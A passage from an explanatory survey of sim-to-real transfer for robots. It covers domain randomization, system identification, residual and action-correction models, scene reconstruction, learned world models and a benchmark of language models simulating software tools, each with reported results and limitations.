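| Automatic, extra large | 0.305 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Automatic, largest | 0.393 | 50 | 42 |

The fairest comparison is between the policies trained with the hand-chosen ranges and the "large" automatic ones, because they had the same training time and settings. In simulation, the policy with hand-chosen ranges did slightly better, averaging 42.5 targets against 40.5. On the real hand, it averaged 2.7, while the policy with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. The last two policies in the table trained for longer and on more computers, so the breadth of their ranges alone may not explain their lead.

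The same method produced a policy for the Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the policy only had to turn the faces and flip the cube without dropping it. Training took months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The best policy completed a full sequence of 43 turns and flips in 2 of 10 trials and at least half of it in 6. In these trials, sensors in the cube measured the angles of its faces. When cameras had to supply the angles, the policy never completed the sequence and got halfway twice. In a commentary on the result, Irpan (2019) noted that OpenAI's simulated hand solved the cube after two months of work and the real hand took another 26 months.

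In simulation, the cube policy showed further signs of adapting through memory. The first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later flips took about 4. When the researchers erased the memory partway through, the next flip took longer, and then the times fell again. The same happened when they kept the memory but suddenly changed the physics.

Other groups have kept using both the task and the algorithm. *DeXtreme* (2022) moved the block task from the protective cage that OpenAI had used to an open laboratory. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) still widens its ranges automatically and reports their breadth in nats per dimension.

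### Teachers that see the hidden parameters

A recurrent policy has to learn how to do the task and how to recognise the variant at the same time. Teacher-student training separates the two. Engineers first train a teacher that receives the true parameters $\xi$, such as friction and load, along with the current reading $o_t$. This makes its job easier, but no real robot has that information. They then train a student with access only to the history $h_t$ of what a real robot can measure. In the simplest form, the student learns to copy the teacher's actions:

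$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\pi_\theta(h_t) - \pi_{\text{teacher}}(o_t, \xi)\right\|^2\right]$$

Only the student runs on the real robot. To match the teacher, it has to infer from its history whatever information the teacher gets directly from $\xi$.

Lee and colleagues (2020) used this approach to train a four-legged robot to cross rough ground. Rapid motor adaptation, a 2021 method also developed for a four-legged robot, leaves less for the second stage to learn from the first. The first stage trains an encoder, which compresses $\xi$ into a short list of numbers, and a policy that acts on that list and the current reading. The second stage leaves the policy unchanged and trains a new network to estimate the list from recent readings and actions. If somebody puts a load on the robot, the estimate changes and the policy adjusts the robot's movements without further training.

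OpenAI's robot hand made less use of information available only in simulation. Its policy learned from noisy measurements, while a second network, needed only during training, estimated future reward from exact positions and speeds.

A student can reproduce a teacher's decisions only if its own readings contain the information behind them. Suppose the teacher grips light cups with 2 newtons and heavy ones with 10, and the student cannot tell them apart. If both kinds are equally common, a student trained with the formula above learns to use 6 newtons, which may crush the light cups and drop the heavy ones.

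### Humanoids in 2025 and 2026

Domain randomization is now part of commercial work on humanoid robots, though companies publish little that outsiders can check. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training one policy on thousands of simulated robots with different physical properties. The company says the policy transferred zero-shot and shows ten of its robots walking with the same network, but it gives no success rate. It also credits a fast controller on the robot that measures motor torque and corrects errors, and it does not separate the controller's contribution from that of randomization.

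Robots that handle objects also need to train on varied scenes. *FetchBot* (2025) trained a robot arm on about a million cluttered scenes made entirely of simulated boxes, then tested it on about 30 real scenes with 40 different retail items.

In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the Unitree G1, the humanoid from the earlier walking example, the longer task of walking to a bowl in an unfamiliar place and picking it up. The robot used cameras on its head and wrist. A scripted controller first produced 150,000 demonstrations in roughly as many simulated indoor scenes. Textures, lights, camera settings, table heights and object positions varied at random, and the controller added small errors to the commands.

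The scripted controller had access to the bowl's exact position and to its own current phase, such as reaching or lifting. The policy that learned to copy it had access to neither and had no memory. Its simulated success rate rose from 40 to 67 percent as the number of demonstrations increased from 5,000 to 50,000, but was still 67 percent at 150,000. Rayyan and colleagues attribute this plateau to the hidden phase. Consistent with this, the copied policy tried to grasp as soon as the bowl was nearby, often from too far away. The researchers then continued training the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a successful fetch and 0 otherwise. Simulated success rose to 83 percent, and the robot learned to keep walking until the bowl was within reach.

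With no real training data, the final policy succeeded in 22 of 30 trials on the real robot (73.3 percent), compared with 17 of 30 for the copied policy. Five extra successes are weak evidence that reinforcement learning helped on the hardware, although the larger simulated tests also showed an improvement. The 83 percent success rate in simulation is probably a little too high, because the team chose the best saved version of the policy by its score on the same 100 simulated starts. The real-robot result also covers only bowls. A version that accepts the names of other objects reached about 62 percent in simulation, and Rayyan and colleagues describe its real trials without giving a success rate.

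Varied scenes were not enough for transfer. When the team swapped the pretrained image-processing network for a different one, the copied policy still succeeded in 42 percent of simulated trials, but in none of 10 real ones. A version that commanded absolute joint positions instead of changes in position succeeded in 45 percent of simulated trials and none of 10 real ones. The list of randomized properties does not include masses or friction. An existing controller, which runs both in simulation and on the robot, handles balance and walking.

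### Cautious policies and missing effects

One objection to domain randomization is that wide ranges prepare a policy for conditions it will never meet, and so make it too cautious in the conditions it does meet. In the earlier example, adding more slippery floors to the training mix would eventually make the slow gait the better of the two fixed gaits on that mix, even if the robot will only walk on dry floors.

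Randomization reduces performance in simulation. The network that estimated the Rubik's cube's orientation from images had an error of 6.5 degrees on simulated images, compared with 4.0 degrees for a version trained without randomization. On real images, the errors were 7.8 degrees with randomization and 129 degrees without it. These results concern perception, so they provide little evidence about cautious movement. None of the hand or humanoid experiments measured caution directly, because that would require a comparison with a policy trained for the real machine's exact parameters, which nobody knows. The block results are some evidence against the objection about caution, since the policy trained with the widest randomization ranges did best on the real hand.

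Giving the policy memory is the main answer, because a policy that can recognise a dry floor does not have to treat it as slippery. Learning to do this takes time. Andrychowicz and colleagues needed about 100 years of simulated experience under full randomization to reach a level of performance that took 3 years without it. OpenAI acknowledged that too much randomization makes learning difficult and too little hinders transfer. Widening the randomization ranges gradually helps. When Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch, wider fixed ranges slowed learning, and the run with growing ranges learned fastest. Faster simulators also help. *Isaac Gym* (2021) reproduced the block task in simulation, and its best run reached 37 targets in a row after 2.5 hours of training.

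The other objection, that no amount of randomization covers an effect missing from every variant, is harder to answer. Chen and colleagues assume that the real system is among the variants, but the real hand was not. Objects sometimes caught on its screw holes, which the simulated hand did not have. The 2018 team also tried having the hand rotate a ball, but never got more than a few rotations in a row, perhaps because they had not varied the parameters for rolling.

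Even a crude substitute can help a lot. Without the added delays, backlash and random forces, performance fell from 13 targets to 2. This is probably because a policy only has to cope with the resulting motion, whatever its cause. If a finger moves less than commanded, the same correction may work whether the cause is friction, backlash or a weak motor. Akkaya and colleagues saw something similar when they put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy had not been trained for any of this but still completed several turns and flips, although the team did not count successes. A screw hole is different because it stops an object at one particular spot, and nothing in the training ranges produced a similar motion.

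Wide ranges also work better when they are centered on settings that already match the real robot fairly well. Before the cube experiments, Akkaya and colleagues sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands and found that the two outer joints of each finger bent together in the simulator but not in the real hand. The team added simulated tendons and pulleys, adjusted them until the movements matched more closely, and reported a significant improvement in performance.

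## Fitting the simulator to real measurements

Measurements can replace some of the guesswork in choosing randomization ranges. An engineer records how the real machine moves, then adjusts the simulator until the simulated machine moves the same way.

### System identification

System identification means estimating a simulator's parameters from measurements of the real system. The engineer runs the robot and records its actions and the readings that followed. A program then puts the simulated robot in the same starting state, replays the recorded actions and compares the two trajectories. It adjusts the parameters and repeats the replay until the trajectories agree as closely as possible. The policy then trains, or continues training, in the adjusted simulator.

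The replay runs without the policy. If the policy chose the actions, its feedback would compensate for a weak motor, and the simulated and real movements could look alike even though the motors differed.

The usual measure of agreement is a sum of squared errors. Let $y_{t,j}$ be the real reading of quantity $j$ at step $t$, and $\hat y_{t,j}(\xi)$ the reading from a simulator with parameters $\xi$. The least-squares estimate is

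$$\hat\xi = \arg\min_{\xi} \sum_{t}\sum_{j} \left(\frac{y_{t,j} - \hat y_{t,j}(\xi)}{\sigma_j}\right)^2$$

Dividing by $\sigma_j$, the typical measurement error of quantity $j$, puts millimetres and degrees on a common scale.

The real motor in the earlier cart moves it only part of the commanded distance. When an engineer commands 0.5, 1 and 2 metres, the cart moves 0.41, 0.79 and 1.61 metres. If the simulator multiplies each command by a factor $k$, the sum of squared differences between the simulated and measured distances is smallest at $k = 0.803$.

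A single number says nothing about how far to trust it. The Bayesian version starts with a distribution $p(\xi)$ that expresses what the engineer believed before the test, and returns a distribution that also accounts for the data $D$. If the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed,

$$p(\xi \mid D) \propto p(\xi)\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\sum_{j} \left(\frac{y_{t,j} - \hat y_{t,j}(\xi)}{\sigma_j}\right)^2\right)$$

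When the engineer has no prior preference among the values, this distribution peaks at the least-squares estimate. With a measurement error of 2 centimetres, the three cart tests put $k$ between about 0.79 and 0.82 with 95 percent probability. The 0.5-metre test alone would give a range of 0.74 to 0.90. The training program can then draw its simulator variants from this distribution, so the policy trains on a wide range of values only where the measurements leave the value uncertain.

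### Different parameters, same data

In an earlier example, a block resisted a push either because it was heavy or because the table was rough. On a level table, a sliding block of mass $m$ with friction coefficient $\mu$ accelerates at $F/m - \mu g$ under a push of force $F$. At 10 newtons, a 1-kilogram block with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a 1.25-kilogram block with a coefficient of about 0.3 both accelerate at 5.1 metres per second squared, so repeating the same push will not distinguish them. But if a policy learns to push with 20 newtons, the first block will accelerate at 15.1 metres per second squared and the second at 13.1.

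The Bayesian version at least preserves this ambiguity. Its distribution includes light blocks on rough tables and heavy blocks on smoother ones, but not heavy blocks on rough tables, which the data rule out. If an engineer gives mass and friction separate ranges, the program will also draw the excluded combinations. A more varied test is the better remedy, since pushes of two different strengths are enough to determine both mass and friction.

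More data cannot fix a simulator that lacks the right parameter. If the cart's gears have backlash and the simulator has only $k$, a hundred times as many measurements will make the distribution over $k$ ten times narrower, but it may narrow around a value that predicts small movements badly.

### Learning the error that remains

No choice of mass or friction will make a rigid link bend. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend a residual model when the simulator's basic assumptions are wrong in this way. The engineer keeps the physics engine $f_{\text{sim}}$ and trains a second model $g$ to predict its error:

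$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t, a_t) + g(s_t, a_t)$$

The training target for $g$ is the difference between the recorded next state and the simulated one. Learning this difference takes less data than learning all the dynamics, because the physics engine already accounts for gravity and the robot's geometry. However, $g$ has to extrapolate for movements unlike the recorded ones, and there it can make the simulator worse.

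*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019), a well-known early success, replaced the simulator's motor model with a learned one. The robot was ANYmal, which has four legs and is about the size of a medium dog. Standard physics describes its legs well, but its motors are much harder to model because each drives its joint through a spring and receives commands through several layers of software with their own delays. An existing model of these motors had nearly a hundred parameters.

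The team trained a small neural network to predict a joint's torque from its speed and from the distance between its actual and commanded positions. The network received both quantities for the present moment and for 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier, because their recent history gives some information about what is happening inside the motor. To collect data, the team used a simple controller to move the feet up and down at many frequencies while people pushed the robot. When the range of frequencies was too narrow, the learned motor model produced unnatural oscillations even in simulation. The team recorded more than a million samples in less than four minutes by measuring each of the 12 identical motors 400 times a second.

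On recordings kept out of training, the network's typical error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for a model that assumes perfect motors. When the trained walking policies controlled the robot, the network's error rose to 0.97, which illustrates how a fit can weaken once a policy moves the robot differently. Policies trained with the learned motor model still walked, ran at 1.5 metres per second (the robot's previous record was 1.2) and got up from all nine fallen positions that the team tried. Policies fell before completing a step if they were trained with perfect simulated motors or with a hand-built motor model that the team had spent more than a week tuning.

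The method used for the racing drone Swift came closer to residual modeling in the strict sense. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) first trained a policy in simulation, then flew it around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in all, while external cameras measured the drone's true position. They used data from these flights to fit two models of the simulator's errors.

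One model covers perception. At racing speed the camera image blurs, and the drone's estimate of its own position drifts. The team modelled this drift with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that produces many plausible error curves. Each curve varies smoothly over time, which is more realistic than noise that is independent at each moment. The other model covers motion. For any state and thrust, it finds the five most similar recorded moments and averages the simulator's acceleration errors at those moments. The team then trained the policy further in the corrected simulator.

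Swift raced three human champions on a track with seven gates, with three laps to a race. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, and it set the fastest time by half a second. It lost ten races, four because it hit the opponent, four because it hit a gate and two because it was slower.

The races show that the whole system worked, but they don't show how much the fitted models contributed, because Swift and the pilots differed in other ways. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots need about 220, and it could sense its own acceleration, though the pilots' cameras had four times the frame rate. In a more specific comparison, run in simulation, three other methods, including one that used domain randomization, could not complete a lap once the team added realistic perception errors or aerodynamics. This test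 favoured Swift because the perception errors came from the same model that Swift had trained with. The other methods improved when they were given that model too, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

Swift also needed more than those 50 seconds of measurement, because the basic simulator already contained aerodynamic coefficients fitted to earlier flights on the same track, and fitted models of the battery and motor controller. All this accuracy was limited to conditions close to those measured, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the system can fail if the lighting changes how the track looks.

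### ASAP and corrections to actions

A learned correction can also go into the simulator's input. Aljalbout and colleagues trace this idea through earlier work that changed the actions sent to a simulator until the simulated movement matched the real one. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applied it to fast whole-body movements on the Unitree G1, the humanoid from the walking example.

They first trained policies in simulation to imitate movements from videos of people, then ran them on the robot and recorded the results. Next they trained a correction network $\pi^\Delta$. The program sets the simulated robot to a recorded real state, applies the recorded action plus the network's correction, and rewards the network when the next simulated state is close to the recorded one. It also penalises large corrections. The corrected simulator is

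$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\left(s_t,\, a_t + \pi^\Delta(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

The original policy then trains further in this simulator, with the correction network frozen. Afterwards it runs on the real robot without the network.

The cart shows why the correction network has to be removed before the policy runs on real hardware. If the real motor delivers 80 percent of each command, the network learns to subtract 20 percent from commands in the simulator. The policy adapts by commanding 1.25 metres to move the cart 1 metre. The real motor already reduces 1.25 metres to 1 metre, so with the network still in place, the cart would lose 20 percent twice and stop at 80 centimetres.

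During data collection, the fast movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke. Gao and colleagues estimated that correcting all 23 joints would take more than 400 recorded movements. They stopped at 100 and corrected only the four ankle joints, whose linkages are hard to simulate.

On the real robot, the average error in body position during a kick fell 18 percent, from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres. For a basketball player's celebration that was not in the correction data, it fell 30 percent, from 159 to 112 millimetres. These reductions are useful, but they cover only two movements. They are also measured against the uncorrected policy, so the real-robot results do not show that ASAP beats ordinary system identification.

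The evidence on that question comes from tests that used a second simulator in place of the real robot. For system identification, the team tried values from a fixed list for the robot's centre of mass, body mass and joint-controller settings. When the researchers replayed one second of movement, the position error was 80.8 millimetres with no fitting, 77.6 with the fitted parameters and 37.9 with ASAP. A more thorough parameter search might have done better.

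These tests also show that how well a simulator fits recorded movements is only loosely related to how good the resulting policy is. The fitted parameters reduced the replay error slightly but made the retrained policies worse on the hardest movements. The policies' error on those movements rose from 148 to 165 millimetres in one stand-in simulator and from 175 to 186 in another, although on the easiest movements in the second simulator it fell from 140 to 127. Similarly, training ASAP's correction network on 1.5-second stretches of movement gave the best replays, but 1-second stretches gave the best policy. Increasing the data from 4,300 to 43,000 samples reduced the policy's error by only 0.65 percent.

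### Rebuilding whole scenes from scans and video

A household robot also needs a simulation of the kitchen it works in. *Reconciling Reality through Simulation* (Li, Torne and colleagues, 2024) presents RialTo, a system for building one. A user scans the scene with a phone app or similar software, which returns a single connected surface. The user then cuts this surface into separate objects in a graphical editor and adds joints, for example to let a drawer slide. Six people who tried this took 25 minutes on average, including about 15 minutes of active work.

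The robot then practises in the reconstructed scene by reinforcement learning, starting from about 15 human demonstrations. A student policy learns from the resulting policy, as in the teacher-student method described earlier, with some real demonstrations mixed in. Across six tasks, such as putting a plate in a rack, RialTo succeeded in 91 percent of real trials when objects started in varied positions, 77 percent with added clutter, and 75 percent when people also interfered during the task. A policy that only imitated 15 demonstrations succeeded in 25, 11 and 5 percent of trials under the same conditions. The team tested imitation with more demonstrations on one task, placing a book on a shelf. Without clutter or interference, imitation of 50 demonstrations succeeded in 40 percent of trials, compared with 90 percent for RialTo.

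RialTo fits the shape of the scene but not its physics, giving every object the same default mass and friction. The demonstrations help keep the policy near behaviour that works in the real world. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning failed completely in three of five tasks. In another task, the policy learned to open a toaster by pushing on its underside, which worked only because the joint was slightly out of place in the simulation.

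The team also found that a policy trained on a scan of a drawer opened the real one in 90 percent of trials, while a policy trained on four other drawers succeeded in 10 percent. Four drawers are very few for domain randomization, so the result mainly shows that a scan is an efficient way to prepare for one known place. Horizon Robotics' *Scaling Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, however, reports that training on one computer-generated scene worked well in that scene but poorly in new ones, and that performance in new scenes improved as the number of training scenes grew.

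Newer systems automate the editing and produce variations of the scan. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single video. It separates the objects, generates a three-dimensional model of each and places the models in a physics engine, taking about five minutes per object. It then makes variants with different objects, layouts and tasks. Ranawaka and colleagues call the initial copy a digital twin, though it lacks the continual updates that the National Academies' definition requires.

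Policies that received only simulated demonstrations of the task succeeded in 99 percent of real trials at putting a pot on a stove and 100 percent at stacking dishes. The dish-stacking policy began as π0.5, a general robot model already trained on data from real robots doing other tasks. On a harder task, putting a marker away, π0.5 reached 60 percent, and adding a small amount of real data raised this to 92 percent. Varying the objects added 50 percentage points on pots that were not in the original scene. The system handles only tabletop scenes. Its masses and friction values come from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, which estimates them from appearance and so cannot determine whether a closed carton is full.

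World Labs, a company that builds world models, makes the broadest claims. In *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), it says that its system trained robots for five tasks, including plugging in cables and moving test tubes, with no real-world training data, and that a robot worked on each task for an hour without human intervention. The post does not give success rates or the number of hour-long runs the company attempted. An hour without intervention can also include failed grasps that the robot retried. The policies may have trained only on simulated data, but World Labs built the simulations from recordings of the real robots, objects and task demonstrations.

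As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have independently tested this system. SimFoundry is the closest published evidence that the general approach works, but Fei-Fei Li of World Labs is one of its co-authors. *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026) presents more than 10,000 hours of simulated robot data and claims, more narrowly, that such data can replace real data "under controlled conditions".

### When the fit goes out of date

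A fitted simulator describes the machine as it was when it was measured. Suppose the cart's policy has learned to command 1.25 metres for every metre, and wear then reduces the motor's output from 80 to 75 percent of the command. The cart now stops about 6 centimetres short for every metre it is meant to travel. A reconstructed kitchen goes out of date even sooner, because people move objects such as the dish rack.

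Some policies tolerate such changes well. Hwangbo and colleagues used theirs on ANYmal for more than three months without retraining, even as the robot gained about 2 kilograms and received a drive with a spring three times as stiff. They had also randomized the robot's masses and dimensions in training. This may explain part of the policy's tolerance, but they did not test a policy without randomization over the same period.

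Otherwise the engineer has to measure again. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a trend towards repeating system identification with data from each round of real tests. A second round does not always improve results quickly. Kaufmann and colleagues refitted Swift's error models after flying the improved policy and found almost no further gain, though they were looking for better performance, not the effects of wear.

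*Real-is-Sim* (2025) describes a system that keeps fitting its simulation while the robot operates, correcting it with real measurements 60 times a second. The policy controls the simulated arm, and the real arm copies its joint positions. *SpatialHarness* (2026) cites related systems that track ropes or keep object positions current so that a robot can avoid collisions. Continual correction can keep the simulated objects in the right places, but it makes the robot depend on the tracking. If the robot's hand blocks the cameras' view of a cup, the policy acts on the simulator's estimate of where the cup is.

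## Simulators learned from data

Whereas a residual model only corrects a physics engine's output, a world model replaces the engine entirely. It is usually a neural network trained on recordings to predict what follows from an action, and its predictions can then be used to train a policy.

### One round of training in a world model

The recordings are sequences of observations and actions, $o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2$ and so on, from a robot, a physics simulator or a computer program. The network $f_\omega$ receives the observations so far and the latest action, and outputs a prediction of the next observation:

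$$\hat o_{t+1} = f_\omega(o_1, \ldots, o_t, a_t)$$

Training adjusts the weights $\omega$ to bring these predictions as close as possible to the recorded observations. To simulate further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as if it were a recorded observation. Nobody writes down equations for gravity or friction, so the network can reproduce their effects only to the extent that they appear in the recordings.

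*SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao et al., 2026) used a world model to train the Unitree G1, the humanoid from the earlier examples, to imitate human movements. The policy receives the last ten sensor readings and the next ten frames of a reference movement, and sets targets for the joints. The world model learns from physics simulator recordings that contain the robot's full state $s_t$, so it needs only the current state and action, plus the friction and a few other properties of the simulated robot.

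Each round starts with data collection. The current policy controls 4,096 copies of the robot in the physics simulator, with random noise added to its actions so that the recordings cover a wider range. The program keeps only the latest 1,000 steps from each copy.

Then the program fits the world model to stretches of eight steps. The model starts from a recorded state, receives the recorded actions one at a time, and predicts each state from its own previous prediction. The main part of the training loss is

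$$\sum_{j=1}^{8} \left\|\hat s_j - s_j\right\|^2$$

An error at the second step also affects the third, so training favours a model that corrects its own mistakes.

With the model's weights frozen, the policy practises inside it. The program draws 4,096 recorded states as starting points, and the policy chooses its own actions from there for 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds. The score of such an imagined rollout is

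$$\hat J = \hat c_0 \hat r_1 + \gamma \hat c_1 \hat r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{31} \hat c_{31} \hat r_{32} + \gamma^{32} \hat c_{32} V(\hat s_{32})$$

Each $\hat r$ is a predicted reward, and each $\hat c$ is the predicted probability that the attempt has not ended in failure by that step. The last term comes from a critic, a second network that estimates the reward that would follow the final imagined state.

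The world model is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in any action would alter the score, including its effects on all later steps. Suppose a model has learned that the cart from the earlier examples moves 0.8 times as far as commanded. The mark is one metre away and the reward for a command $a$ is $-(1 - 0.8a)^2$. At $a = 1$ the derivative is 0.32, which shows without any trial that a larger command is better, and repeated small increases lead to a command of 1.25 metres. If the model had learned a factor of 0.9, the same calculation would lead to 1.11 metres, and the real cart would stop 11 centimetres short.

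After the update, the policy collects new data in the physics simulator. If the policy has found a movement that scores well only in the world model, the robot falls in the physics simulator, and the world model's next round of training includes data from that fall.

### Why the imagined rollouts are short

A learned simulator's prediction errors compound over a rollout, as the simulation lemma describes. Liao and colleagues say their model stays stable over indefinitely long rollouts, but a stable rollout can still drift from what the physics simulator would produce.

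Derivatives can also grow very large over a long rollout, because the effect of the first action on the last state is a product of one factor per step. If each step magnifies a small change by 10 percent, 32 steps magnify it about 21 times and 128 steps almost 200,000 times. A few rollouts with such large derivatives can then dominate the update.

The critic makes short rollouts workable, because the model has to be accurate only up to the point where the critic's estimate begins. Liao and colleagues tested this on 40 movement clips. With a critic, training was fastest at 32 steps. Going from 64 to 128 steps nearly tripled the time needed to reach a target return and lowered the final result. At 8 steps, training never reached the target, and without a critic it also failed at 16. When the researchers pushed the simulated robot, a policy trained with a critic recovered its balance within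 2.4 seconds. A policy trained without one kept stumbling even after the lightest push, probably because the reward for recovering often came after the 32 steps had ended.

### Three hours against seven days

Liao and colleagues compare their policy with *SONIC* (2025), an earlier system that trains a humanoid to imitate a large library of movements. They claim that after 3 hours of training on one graphics card, SuperMimic achieved a higher return than SONIC, which had trained for 7 days on 128 cards.

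The return in this claim is the total reward over a movement divided by the highest possible total, measured in a physics simulator with fixed friction and no sensor noise. Both systems had trained on the 129,514 test movements, so the test measures how completely each policy covers its training library. SuperMimic failed on 25 of the movements after 3 hours, and on none after 9.8 hours on two cards. SONIC failed on 179, which is still a success rate of 99.86 percent. The test used the failure rule SuperMimic had trained with, which includes a limit on tilt that SONIC's own rule lacks.

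By Liao and colleagues' figures, SONIC used about 7,200 times as many card-hours as they did. But their card has up to 5.5 times the peak speed of SONIC's, SONIC trained on 2.3 times as much movement data, and *SONIC* reports 9,000 card-hours where Liao and colleagues count about 21,000. After adjusting for all three differences, SONIC still used more than 200 times as much computing.

A more controlled comparison also favours the world model. On the 40 clips, SuperMimic reached a return of 0.82 within 1.2 hours on one card. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained directly in the physics simulator with the same rewards and network sizes, and reached 0.60 in 18 hours on one card and 0.72 on eight.

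Liao and colleagues provide much less evidence from the real G1. They show one policy performing a skipping jump, a side roll and two kinds of flip, but give no success rate and no comparison with SONIC on hardware, so the claim about 3 hours and 7 days does not extend to the real robot.

The world model also never received data from the robot. It approximates a physics simulator that is itself an approximation, and the team relied on domain randomization of friction, joint calibration and the torso's centre of mass to bridge the remaining gap. The world model speeds up training because it runs more than ten times as fast as the simulator and its derivatives let the policy learn from far fewer imagined steps. The team left out the random pushes that similar projects use in training because the model could not predict them.

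In *Trust What Repeats*, Dang and Edelkamp (2026) tested their own version of SuperMimic on 353 movements that no actor had performed in the training data. It reached an average return of 0.953 out of 1, again in simulation, so the method does more than memorise its library.

### Improvements that exist only in the model

Dang and Edelkamp also tested whether the world model's gradients gave the right direction for changing the policy's actions to increase the return. For thousands of starting states, they shifted the actions slightly in that direction, ran them in the physics simulator, and compared the actual change in return with the predicted one. They sorted the results by the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the predicted return responds to changes in the actions.

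| Gradient, relative to the median | Share of the predicted change that the simulator confirmed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | 94% |
| 1 to 3 times | 81% |
| 3 to 10 times | 48% |
| 10 to 30 times | 12% |
| Above 30 times | 1% |

So the model was least reliable where it predicted the largest improvements. Fewer than 1 in 200 rollouts fell in the bottom row, but they made up 22 percent of the total gradient. This resembles the selection effect described earlier, except that a policy that follows the gradient moves directly towards the errors.

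The gradient's direction was right more often than its size. Even when a gradient was more than 10 times the median size, the return changed in the predicted direction in 65 to 76 percent of cases. Dang and Edelkamp therefore kept the direction and capped each rollout's gradient at 10 times the median. The cap and changes to where practice starts together raised the average return on new movements from 0.953 to 0.967 and roughly halved the number of clips on which the robot kept falling.

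Contact with the ground is a likely source of such errors. In *DynaMimic*, Xing, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot getting up from the floor. Straightening the elbow lifts the torso while the palm is on the ground, but mostly moves the arm once the palm has left it. A network that predicts the next state directly has to learn this abrupt switch from examples. Xing and colleagues' network predicts only the contact forces and a small correction, which are used with the known equations of motion to compute the next state. They also constrained the forces so that the ground can push a foot up but never pull it down, and sideways force cannot exceed what friction allows. Across 60 movements, their policy's average position error was 18.6 percent lower than SuperMimic's. A real humanoid, the A3, used their policies to get up from the floor, turn a cartwheel and vault over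 a box.

### Video world models for robots and cars

Other world models predict camera images, which suits tasks where the objects present and their masses are unknown. A network trained only on squared error would produce blurred images when several outcomes are possible, because it learns to predict their average. If a cup could tip left or right, the predicted image would be a blur of both. Many video models avoid this by starting from random noise and removing it in stages, which produces one sharp outcome at a time.

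NVIDIA offers a family of such models called Cosmos. Cosmos-Predict2.5 continues a video from a text description and some starting frames. Cosmos-Transfer2.5 turns an image from a conventional simulator into a photorealistic version of the same scene. According to *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* (2026), a robotics newsletter, the robot company 1X uses Cosmos-Transfer2.5 for its NEO Gamma robot, and Skild AI uses it to produce training data. The newsletter has no figures on how much this helps their robots.

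A video model used to train policies or test plans must also respond to actions. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) builds such a model on Cosmos-Predict2.5. Because robot recordings are scarce, it uses about 44,700 hours of first-person video of people doing everyday tasks. Most of these videos have no record of the person's movements, so a separate network compresses the change between two successive frames into a short list of numbers. A second network must reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and this list. The list is too short to describe the whole image, so it mostly captures the movement and can substitute for an action label. *DreamDojo* then trains the model further on recordings from the target robot, with the robot's actual commands.

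The finished model produces 10.81 frames per second and can run for more than a minute without visible degradation. Its proposed uses are controlling a simulated robot remotely, scoring policies, and testing plans before acting. *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* cites a correlation of 0.995 between simulated and real success rates on a fruit-packing task, and a 17 percent gain in real success when the robot rehearsed in the model first. Neither figure comes from training a policy inside the model. The newsletter treats the correlation as unsettled until a laboratory outside NVIDIA reproduces it.

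Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a scene from a written description and updates it as a user or agent moves through it. The Waymo World Model builds on Genie 3 and generates camera and laser-scanner data from driving commands, road layouts and text, so that Waymo can simulate rare driving situations. Both are known mainly from demonstrations, which are weak evidence about whether a policy trained inside them would work in the real world.

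Gao and colleagues say that earlier video models often responded poorly to counterfactual actions, meaning actions other than those in the recording. They blame this partly on training data that consist mostly of expert demonstrations. If every recorded hand that approaches a cup goes on to grasp it, a network can predict the grasp from the image alone, without using the commanded action. When a policy training in the model then commands a reach that misses by three centimetres, the model may still show a successful grasp, and the policy would earn reward for inaccurate reaching.

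DreamDojo's remedies include using more varied data and linking commands more closely to images. The model receives each group of four commands with the frames they affect, instead of receiving the whole sequence of commands at once. The most direct remedy is the last step of the SuperMimic loop, which is to run the new policy and record its failures. This takes more work when the original is a real kitchen than when it is a physics simulator.

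Objects can also change shape, vanish or appear, because nothing in a video model forces it to keep track of them. If a hand hides a cup for a few seconds, the model may show a different cup when the hand moves away. Gao and colleagues added a training term that compares the model's change from one frame to the next with the real change, and found that objects stayed whole more often.

### Language models that play the environment

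Software agents read text and call tools, for example to change a booking or delete a file. A language model can simulate the tools by writing the reply to each call. This saves the work of building a test system, but the model also has to keep track of what each call has changed in the simulated system.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well seven language models do this, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of the 400 test cases gave the model the complete current state of a small program, one tool call and the code the call would run. The model had to predict the reply and every change to the stored data, and the benchmark compared its answer with the result of running the code.

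When the call changed nothing, the models got the stored data right in 99 to 100 percent of cases. This is weak evidence of skill, because a model that always answered "no change" would score 100 percent on those cases. When the call did change something, the models were right in only 10 to 23 percent of cases. Letting them reason before answering raised this only slightly, to 19 to 25 percent. In a larger set with 100 cases for each number of changes, accuracy was 53 to 81 percent for one change, 22 to 39 percent for two, and 1 to 6 percent for five.

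These scores are strict, since one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. In about a quarter of the failures with three or more changes, the correct data included a value, such as a clock time, that no model could have worked out from the code. In one case a model identified all five fields that had to change but failed because its timestamp was 34 seconds off, an error that would hardly matter to most agents.

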